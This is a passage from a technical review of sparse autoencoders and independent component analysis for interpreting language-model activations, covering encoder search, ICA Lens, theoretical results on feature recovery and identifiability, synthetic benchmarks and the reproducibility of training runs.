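Other experiments keep the dictionary fixed and replace only the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, using a greedy search called orthogonal matching pursuit. The search closed most of the gap between the paper's highly compressed dictionaries and larger ones in how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. However, it processed only 13,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

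A better search doesn't help much if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with new combinations of familiar sources. Searching with the SAE's own dictionary failed to close the gap, while searching with the true dictionary recovered the sources almost perfectly. The SAE's learned directions were substantially wrong, so the researchers concluded that dictionary learning is the main bottleneck. On real activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, a search with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight classification datasets.

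Vafaii and colleagues think the two problems are linked because wrong codes lead to wrong dictionary updates. Their method has no encoder and instead infers each code by repeated correction. It also adjusts the dictionary updates so that rare sources aren't learned more slowly than common ones. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it matched public JumpReLU SAEs at classifying concepts from single latents after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs. This is good evidence that searching for codes can be practical for language models, though Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts had mixed results.

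Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder because an iterative search might be "too strong" and recover features that the network can't use, since the next layer also reads the activations with a linear layer and a simple non-linearity. Estimates by Barin-Pacela and colleagues give this concern some mathematical support. For a million possible features with 100 active, they estimate that a search needs about 920 dimensions, while reading off each strength with a weighted sum needs about 20,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, and the fuller formula for random matrices gives nearly 2,000 for the search. A transformer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore hold codes that a search can recover but a weighted sum can't. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a layer's activations are the product of many rounds of computation, so matching the power of a single layer is too restrictive.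 A feature that the next layer can't read might also become readable several layers later. Interventions can help settle individual cases, because changing a feature that the network doesn't use should have little effect on its output.

### The first SAEs on language models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the detailed analysis used one with 4,096. Similar latents often had similar decoder directions, but their encoder weights tilted away from each other, which helped the SAE distinguish them. The SAE had thus learned to compensate for part of the limitation of encoding in a single pass.

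In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe it from text that activated it strongly, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, the SAE latents scored higher than neurons, random directions, directions of greatest variance and ICA components.

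The reconstructions were far from complete. Replacing the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty, the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth, with no kink that would suggest a natural number of active latents. They took this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition.

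ICA was the best of the alternatives to the SAE, although these results helped give it a reputation as a weak method. It was comparable to the SAE in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any advantage over the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues also gave ICA less data because it converged slowly, about 4 million activation vectors compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. They suggested that ICA did relatively well because interference from many features makes the distribution along a random direction nearly Gaussian, so the direction of a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. Interpretability scores did rise with kurtosis, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table).

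### Making ICA work on activations

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to embeddings, the vectors that represent words or longer texts, and found interpretable directions. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) interprets each component by the words that score highest and lowest on it. In an English–Finnish translation task, the most prominent component corresponded imperfectly to vocabulary related to Finnish translation. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) applied ICA to a model that processes images and text, and found some components that respond to one kind of object and others that respond to one region of the image.

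Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that ICA's poor reputation on language models comes from standard software. Ordinary FastICA, run on one million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Some tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the fit. The usual stopping rule also requires every component to settle, so the whole layer fails if a few keep oscillating. Liu and Han made three repairs.

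1. They divide every activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. This raised the number of successful layers from 2 to 8.
2. If the strict rule fails, they accept a layer once 95% of its components have settled, and flag the others as unstable. This raised the number to 10.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The first repair divides each vector by its length, which divides all of its source strengths by the same number. Sources that were independent before the division then share a common factor, so Comon's theorem no longer guarantees that ICA will find them. The case for the repaired method therefore depends on the quality of its components.

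Liu and Han fitted the repaired method to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They used one million activation vectors for each layer of the residual stream and fitted the token embeddings separately. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2, was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. One million is also fewer than the 4 million activation vectors that Cunningham and colleagues used for ICA, so a shortage of data was probably not the main reason for ICA's weak results in 2023, though the models and scoring were different.

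To check what the method had found, Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along random directions, SAE decoder directions and ICA directions. Activations were close to Gaussian along random directions and clearly heavier-tailed along SAE directions. ICA directions had the highest kurtosis in all three models, but this mainly shows that the optimisation worked, since ICA optimises for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not explicitly reward kurtosis. It fits the earlier observation that a rarely active source has very high kurtosis, so searching for sparse directions should find some of the same directions as searching for non-Gaussian ones.

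### What the components respond to

Liu and Han then drew 50 stable components at random from each model. For each one, an annotator proposed a label from the strongest examples and tested it on new sentences. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence.

Testing the labels on new sentences makes these figures more convincing than they would be if the labels rested on top examples alone. One component labelled "After" scored −22.4 (the sign is arbitrary in ICA) on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", and only −1.0 on "when" in the same position. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with further sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

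However, the second expert saw the original labels before writing the tests, and the annotators labelled each component only on the side with its strongest example. The audit also covered only ICA components, so we can't tell whether SAE latents, or even random directions, would have done as well under the same procedure.

Most of the labels describe simple patterns. Ninety-eight of the sampled components responded to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. To measure how much context a component needed, Liu and Han cut away earlier text and found the fewest final tokens for which the component still ranked among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. They averaged this number, up to a limit of 11 tokens, over each component's strong examples. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

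The "After" component needs only one token and has an excess kurtosis of 298, about the same as an on–off source active on one token in 300. A component in Gemma that responds to a reference back to one of two recent alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average, and its excess kurtosis is only 9.8. ICA can therefore find contextual features, but its criterion gives most weight to features tied to particular tokens. These are also the easiest to label, because the trigger is visible in the examples. The direction for a plan or a belief about the user may not be among the most non-Gaussian.

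Some ICA components follow a topic across several words. One in GPT-2 Small became active at "bank" and remained active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", but stayed near zero in a sentence about a library. In the sentence about the bank, the strongest SAE latents mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

### Comparison with SAE latents

Liu and Han also tested whether ICA components are useful for classifying text. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognise a concept, such as world news, from only a few components or latents, chosen because their average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. Over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat a less compute-intensive kind of sparse coding and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. ICA's small number of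 components doesn't explain the result, because SAEs with reduced dictionaries did worse than ICA on the one layer where Liu and Han compared them.

They then removed the components most associated with one class of text and measured the damage to a classifier for that class and to classifiers for other classes. When they removed a small or moderate number, ICA damaged the intended classifier more selectively than the SAEs did. When they removed many, the SAEs were competitive and sometimes did better. Comparing the methods by number removed is uneven, because GPT-2 Small has at most 768 ICA components per layer, while its SAE has around 30,000 latents. Removing 50 components therefore takes out a much larger share of the total than removing 50 latents. Liu and Han caution that the score also depends on the benchmark's settings and shouldn't count as evidence on its own.

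The two methods find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. The table shows the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among the audited components.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

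In 768 dimensions, the best match among 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. The median for GPT-2 Small is well above chance, but the lowest value is not. In all three models, the nearest SAE latent was active on the component's top example in the median and highest cases, but inactive in the lowest case. The lowest case in GPT-2 Small is a component for the word "water". Neither audit gave it a low-confidence label, so a poor match doesn't mean that the component is meaningless. Still, a cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, which is too wide to say that the two methods have found the same feature.

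Barez and colleagues accept that ICA can perform about as well as SAEs, but note that a network's features may not be independent. As in the dispute over brain scans, ICA's success doesn't show that the features are independent.

### At most one component per dimension

ICA can't return more components than the layer has dimensions, so it must miss some features if the layer represents more than that. For example, if three sources lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, ICA has to return two perpendicular directions. No two of the sources are perpendicular, so at most one output can match a source. If the sources are independent and have the same variance and kurtosis, the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction of the plane, at half the value for a single source, so kurtosis can't be used to find even one source's direction.

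The problem is less severe in hundreds of dimensions, where many features can be nearly perpendicular and those with the heaviest tails can still stand out. ICA might then find several hundred real features, almost all easy to label, while missing thousands of others in the same space. But it would also produce easily labelled components if the layer had no superposition and only as many features as dimensions, so the success of *ICA Lens* is compatible with both possibilities. Because *ICA Lens* found many readable directions without assuming superposition, finding such directions with an SAE is not evidence for superposition either.

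Reconstruction error can't show whether ICA components are features, because a full set of components is only a change of coordinates and reproduces the normalised activation vectors exactly either way. The codes aren't sparse, because a typical token has a non-zero score on almost every component. Liu and Han's examples list the five strongest components for each token. If the layer uses superposition, the features that ICA misses contribute to many components at once, including the hundreds with weaker scores that such a list leaves out.

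## What has been proved about recovering features

Readable components and accurate reconstructions are both compatible with the wrong features, so several researchers have tried to prove when a sparse method must find the right ones. Their theorems concern three different claims:

- the method recovers the true features;
- every training run on the same data returns the same dictionary;
- every run gives the same activation vector the same code.

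If every run recovered the truth, the runs would agree, but their agreement doesn't prove that they recovered it. In the two-microphone example, a method that always returned the raw recordings would give the same wrong answer every time. Fixing the dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes either, because two codes can fit the same data point.

### Recovery when features almost never coincide

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study whether an SAE recovers the true features. They assume that an activation vector is exactly Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions and x lists the features' strengths. The strengths are non-negative and independent, and each is zero with the same probability. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and it uses the same directions to encode the activation vector and to reconstruct it.

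An SAE with at least as many latents as features has a closed-form solution. If the features that share dimensions form regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs or triangles, the SAE's best directions are the true feature directions, and any spare latents stay at zero. The SAE then estimates the feature strengths as ReLU(WᵀWx).

These estimates can be wrong even though the directions are right. Take three directions at 120 degrees and true strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Each latent reads its own feature's strength minus half the sum of the other two:

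0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

After the ReLU, the SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0). Because the three directions sum to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every true strength gives another code that reconstructs the input exactly, (0.4, 0.2, 0). This is the sparsest exact code without negative strengths.

| Code | Active features | Squared error in the activation vector | Squared error in the code |
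|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsest exact code (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| SAE (0.3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Three active features in two dimensions are too many for any sparse method to recover, so even a perfect search would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). The one-pass encoder fails to find even that code. The reconstruction error reflects little of this failure, since the SAE still accounts for 75% of the activation vector's squared length.

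Another example from Cui and colleagues has no reconstruction error. One feature has strength 0.5 and a dimension to itself. Two others, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the three features, so the weakest appears to be the strongest.

The closed form is less general than the theorem states. In a plane, four latents that point up, down, left and right reconstruct every activation vector exactly, whatever the features are. The three true directions leave an error in the example above, so they can't be the best choice for an SAE with four or more latents. The same construction works in any space with at least twice as many latents as dimensions, and most SAEs have more than that. The proof shows that the average error is zero, but this can happen when errors in opposite directions cancel. The examples of failure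 still stand because they use the true directions.

Cui and colleagues also have a positive result. The true directions fit perfectly if features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, and if no two directions have a positive overlap. The active feature's latent then has the correct strength, and every other latent has a value of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero. Both conditions are hard to meet. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions without positive overlaps, so a layer of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 4,608. Cui and colleagues note that TopK or JumpReLU could tolerate some positive overlap.

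They further state that this solution is unique when there are exactly as many latents as features. The written proof works through the case of two perpendicular features and extends the conclusion to all others. With three perpendicular features, however, there is a second perfect solution:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, −1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1, −1)/√2 | (−1, 1, 1)/√2 |
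| Reading for feature 1 alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Reading for feature 2 alone | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reading for feature 3 alone | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the two active directions by 0.71 and adding them gives back each feature exactly, yet every latent responds to two features. The theorem assumes more features than dimensions, but adding a pair of opposite features in a fourth dimension meets that condition, and the second solution still works. A sparsity penalty would rule out this solution, which uses two latents where one is enough. Inputs with two active features would also rule it out. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, this SAE returns (1, 1, −1) instead of (1, 1, 0). Features therefore need to be rare, but without a penalty they must also occur together often enough to rule out a false solution.

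In artificial data with 200 features and 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer. As a partial remedy for less sparse data, they proposed giving more weight to reconstructing the dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On the small language model Pythia-160M, this made another model more accurate at predicting latents from written descriptions, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The latents became easier to describe, but Pythia's true features remain unknown.

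### Where training can stop

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed a wider family of methods, in which the encoder and decoder can use different directions. They assume that an average input contains at most about one active feature. The total error is then approximately a sum over features, and this sum is zero exactly when the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature on its own. If there are more latents than features, the sum is zero for many different SAEs, including some in which no latent matches any feature.

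Training might also stop before it reaches a perfect fit. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two perpendicular features share latent 1, while latent 2 never activates. Latent 1 has activation 1 for either feature, and its decoder direction is (1/2, 1/2), the average of the two. This decoder is the best possible for this encoder, and no small change to the encoder reduces the error while the decoder stays fixed. Latent 2 gets no training signal because it is never active, so the SAE stays at a squared error of 1/2 on each feature.

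Tang and colleagues proved that such points are common. One exists for every arrangement an encoder can produce in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. At these points, changing either matrix alone can't reduce the loss. Training adjusts both matrices at once, so it may still escape, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training reaches such a point.

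The paper's benchmark suggests that the danger depends heavily on the method. It has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time. About ten are therefore active at once, well outside the range of the theory. A TopK SAE found 84.9% of the features to within a cosine of 0.95, whereas a ReLU SAE with an l1 penalty found none. Fixing some latents to known directions, which the paper calls feature anchoring, raised the TopK figure for the remaining features to 87.6%, but it requires knowing some feature directions in advance.

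### Why a classifier's activations might be linear

Both analyses take it for granted that activations are sums of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive this from training for one kind of network, a classifier. Each input comes from a list of sources z, and an invertible function of any shape turns z into the input. The network computes an activation vector h(z) and predicts the label from weighted sums of its entries. The key assumption is that the true log-odds between any two labels y and y′ are also a weighted sum of the sources. If the classifier learns the true probabilities, the two must match for every pair of labels:

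(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z,

where the vectors u are the network's output weights and the vectors w the true ones. The right side is linear in z, so the part of h that affects the predictions must be linear too. This gives h(z) = Az + ν(z), where the output weights ignore ν, which can have any shape.

A layer can only achieve this if it has at least as many dimensions as there are independent weighted sums of sources that the labels depend on. This number can be smaller than the number of sources. If labels depend on 16 sources through eight weighted sums, eight dimensions are enough. With fewer dimensions than weighted sums, a linear code has to ignore some direction in z that affects the labels, and the classifier can usually predict better if the code is nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt confirmed this with labels that depended on eight weighted sums. A nonlinear encoder beat a linear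 one in layers with two, four or six dimensions, while both were nearly perfect with eight or ten.

Sparsity then makes it possible to recover more sources than there are dimensions. Zhou and Klindt prove that if at most k sources are active and the true mixing matrix has spark greater than 2k, then A has the same spark as that matrix. The uniqueness result for sparse codes therefore applies to Az if A is known.

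One experiment tested recovery with 16 sources in eight dimensions. When the mixing matrix A was known, an l1 search recovered the sources almost perfectly. When dictionary learning estimated A from the activations alone, the average correlation with the true sources was about 0.86 for one active source and notably lower for two or three. Learning the dictionary was therefore the weak step, even in a very small problem. The encoder was linear by design, so the result doesn't show whether training produces linear codes.

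A language model is also a classifier, with the possible next tokens as labels, but the theorem applies to the activations just before the output weights, and researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. If next-token probabilities depend on more weighted sums than the layer has dimensions, the theorem predicts a nonlinear code. An SAE also has to reconstruct the whole activation vector, including any part that the output weights map to zero.

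Zhou and Klindt also used real activations to test a looser prediction, that if some neurons each track one true source, similar neurons should appear in other networks trained on similar data. They scored how interpretable each neuron was and found its highest correlation with any neuron in a second system. More interpretable neurons had better matches in all twelve directed comparisons among four vision models. The relationship was weaker among three language models, which they tested on single words. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and match strength were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. None of these experiments used a sparse method, so they support the idea of shared, interpretable neurons but don't show that features in superposition can be recovered.

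### The same dictionary with different codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines only whether independent training runs agree, because nobody can compare an SAE's output with a language model's true features. It defines an SAE as identifiable if, with unlimited data, every run gives nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign.

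Their first theorem shows that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. Every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the first two and also of the last two. The point (1, 1), for example, has the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and, approximately, (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore fit the data equally well without sharing any active latents. The dictionary is deliberately bad, and the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs learn dictionaries like it.

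The restricted isometry property would exclude such cases, because it keeps directions that are active together close to perpendicular. Checking it for every combination is hopeless, since 4,096 latents contain about 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the combined active latents of any two codes that the SAE actually produces. They prove that two SAEs with equally large dictionaries must nearly agree if both satisfy this condition and three others:

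1. Latents occur in varied combinations. For each latent, some pair of codes has only that latent in common.
2. The strengths within each combination vary in enough different ways.
3. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation vector with a very small error.

The argument is geometric. Each combination of active latents spans a subspace of activation space. If two SAEs both fit the data closely, their subspaces must nearly coincide. Two subspaces that share only one latent intersect along that latent's direction, so matching the intersections also matches the individual latents. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, the differences between the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes also go to zero.

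After the paper's acceptance, the researchers formalised the main argument in the proof checker Lean and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They replaced it and have now verified the central bounds in Lean. The step that derives those variations from a probability distribution still has only a written proof.

If the network's features form a dictionary of the same size that satisfies the same conditions, the theorem also applies with the true decomposition in place of the second SAE. A trained SAE that meets the conditions must then nearly match the true decomposition. But this argument assumes most of what interpretability researchers want to find out, and Nelson and colleagues do not claim to have recovered true features.

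With 40 active latents and activation vectors of length 1, the theorem also requires an error below 0.01 on every input. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had typical errors of about 0.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these SAEs agree.

#### The identifiable SAE

The theory led Nelson and colleagues to three changes to a TopK SAE.

1. Keep the readings with the largest absolute values, so that strengths can be negative and one latent can replace two opposite ones.
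2. Penalise overlaps between directions that are likely to be active together, namely those of the 2k latents with the largest readings on each input.
3. Replace the one-pass encoder with five rounds of correction.

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) uses the first two changes, and a second version adds the third. The table gives the squared reconstruction error, then the agreement between runs, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is a vision model.

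| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.447, 0.11 | 0.166, 0.40 | 0.217, 0.52 |
| TopK with signed strengths | 0.318, 0.49 | 0.177, 0.63 | 0.235, 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318, 0.49 | 0.179, 0.53 | 0.237, 0.59 |
| iSAE with five-round encoder | 0.001, 1.00 | 0.148, 0.38 | 0.191, 0.36 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes made the runs agree almost perfectly. Part of the gain came from how closely the method matched the data. Each of the 4,096 true directions could have a positive or negative strength, so an ordinary TopK SAE would have needed two latents per direction, but it had only 4,096 latents.

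On real activations, no version beat ordinary TopK on both error and agreement between runs. The five-round encoder had the lowest error but the least agreement. By another measure, the changes helped on Pythia, reducing the distance between the codes of two runs from 0.49 to between 0.21 and 0.30. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, though they allow that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that real activations don't have a single sparse decomposition for the runs to agree on.

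The first two changes also build in assumptions about the features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions could represent two different features, which a signed latent would merge into one. The penalty pushes directions apart whether or not the true ones overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) found in *Superposition Without Interference?* that SAE directions for Gemma 2 2B became nearly perpendicular only when they added such a penalty. An SAE that meets the isometry condition because of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the network's own features meet it.

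### Which premises the theorems support

The argument that an SAE's outputs are the network's own features depended on six premises. Each group of researchers assumes some of these premises to study others.

| Work | Assumes | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Activations are sums of fixed directions; features vary independently and almost never coincide; training finds the best fit | The true dictionary is one of the best fits, but not always the only one |
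| Tang and colleagues | Activations are sums of fixed directions; about one feature or fewer is active | None; the results are evidence against a unique fit and against training always finding it |
| Zhou and Klindt | Few sources are active; the classifier learns the true probabilities | Activations are sums of fixed directions just before the output; codes are unique if the matrix is known |
| Nelson and colleagues | A sparse dictionary fits almost exactly; latents occur in varied combinations; training finds such a fit | Only one dictionary and one set of codes fit, up to small differences |

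None of the theorems here proves that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the true dictionary when features are in superposition. The sixth premise calls for a check other than the fit. Comparing training runs is only a limited check, because they can all agree on a wrong answer.

### How many active features would fit in a language model

All of the positive results need few active features, and compressed sensing gives a rough idea of how few. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Suppose that one of its layers represents a million features. By the rule of thumb n ≥ 2k ln(m/k), 100 active features need

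2 × 100 × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 1,840 dimensions,

so they would fit. With 160 active features, the requirement rises to about 2,800 dimensions, which is more than the layer has. The limit is about 128.

The total number of features is a guess, but it matters less than the number active at once. With ten million features instead of one million, 100 active features would need about 2,300 dimensions and would still just fit. Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token. The L0 of a TopK SAE doesn't measure this, because researchers choose the L0 before training. Nelson and colleagues used 40, and Miller and colleagues used 20.

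The rule also assumes a known, random dictionary and a full search for every code. An SAE has to learn its dictionary and usually computes each code in one pass, so its limit is probably well below 128. Beyond the rule's limit, a full search would still find a code that fits the activation vector exactly, but usually the wrong one.

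## What tests with known answers and repeated training show

Engineers who separate voices can score a method against clean recordings of each speaker, but nobody has such a reference for features, so interpretability researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. The most common is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces. Researchers also test whether another language model can describe what activates a latent, whether a single latent is enough to classify a text, and whether editing a few latents changes one fact in the model's output and nothing else.

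Since good scores don't guarantee correct features, researchers also use stronger tests. They can make artificial activations from directions they chose, or train the same SAE several times and see which latents reappear. They can also compute the usual scores for SAEs that had little chance to learn any features, which should be low.

### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation vector by adding up about 20 of these directions, each with a strength near 1. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching how the data was made. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own, which pushes common,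 general features into the first latents.

In one version of the data, every direction was active equally often. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about once in 16 samples to once in 316,000.

| SAE | Directions found, equal frequencies | Directions found, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

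With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. By a rough calculation, even 3,200 random directions unrelated to the data can explain about 64%, if we pick the 20 that overlap most with each data point, add them up in proportion to their overlaps, and scale the sum suitably.

When some directions were more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Finding the others would barely improve the training objective, because the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity and the most common 43% account for about 99%.

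The test is also harsh. The counting rule n ≥ 2k ln(m/k) asks for

2 × 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 203 dimensions,

which is twice as many as the data have. Exact codes are therefore probably out of reach even for a full search that knows the dictionary, and a single pass does worse. If every active direction has strength 1, interference gives each reading a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions then have a reading above 1, and only about 7 of the 20 strongest readings belong to directions that are really active. TopK still found nearly all the directions when they were equally common, presumably because the interference averages out over many samples. A dictionary can thus be recoverable when the codes are not.

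Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in each sample, which reduces the number of alternative solutions that training can reach. They think the advantage is specific to the artificial data, because on a real model TopK did no better than the other SAEs against random baselines.

### A larger benchmark with fewer collisions

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. By the counting rule, about 420 dimensions are enough for this test, so a full search with the true dictionary should recover most codes. The directions also overlap less. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.37 in the 100-dimensional test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the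 size of Gemma 2 2B would have a similar level of overlap if it represented a billion features.

In other ways the benchmark is harder. Many features can be active only when a more general feature is active, and some are never active together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

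Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent by F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on exactly the samples that contain its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar scores. No SAE came near a perfect score at any L0, because at higher L0 the latents were active on more of the samples that contained their features but also on more samples that didn't.

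A logistic regression trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Like an SAE's encoder, it computes one weighted sum per feature and applies a threshold, so the limits of a single-pass encoder don't explain the SAEs' lower scores. Curved features don't explain them either, because every activation vector in the benchmark is a sum of fixed directions. Most of the gap must come from what the SAEs learn without labels.

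#### When a better search fits noise

Matching pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a greedy search that picks one latent at a time. They explained the most variance on SynthSAEBench but recovered its features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though it recovered the true features less well. A simple calculation suggests that this is because a search can gain more from latents that match no true feature when the space is more crowded. In 256 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the squared length of whatever remains, compared with less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions.

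This complicates the case for replacing the one-pass encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a search recovers sources almost perfectly when it has the true dictionary. But when training must also learn the dictionary, a good search can fit the data even with a wrong dictionary, which weakens the training signal that would correct it. The narrow dictionaries probably make this worse, since three quarters of the features have no latent of their own.

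The ranking of the other methods depends on how researchers train them. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last in feature recovery instead of first, with an average best-match cosine of 0.31 at 20 active latents, while TopK again came first, with 0.64. The two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, so neither result settles which architecture is better.

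### Training the same SAE again

On a real language model, researchers can at least check whether repeated SAE training finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

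Other groups used different measures. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) averaged the cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs and, for each latent in one of them, counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) applied Paulo and Belrose's strict measure to SAEs trained on different amounts of data.

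| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of latents shared, strict | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Share of latents shared, strict | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that a decoder direction returns | 0.75 |

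All these results are far above chance. In Pythia-160M, the best match expected by chance has a cosine of only about 0.15. The higher figures come from smaller dictionaries and from comparisons that leave out the encoder, so they are consistent with the lower ones. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with more latents and a higher L0, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia, where their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly.

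#### Which latents come back

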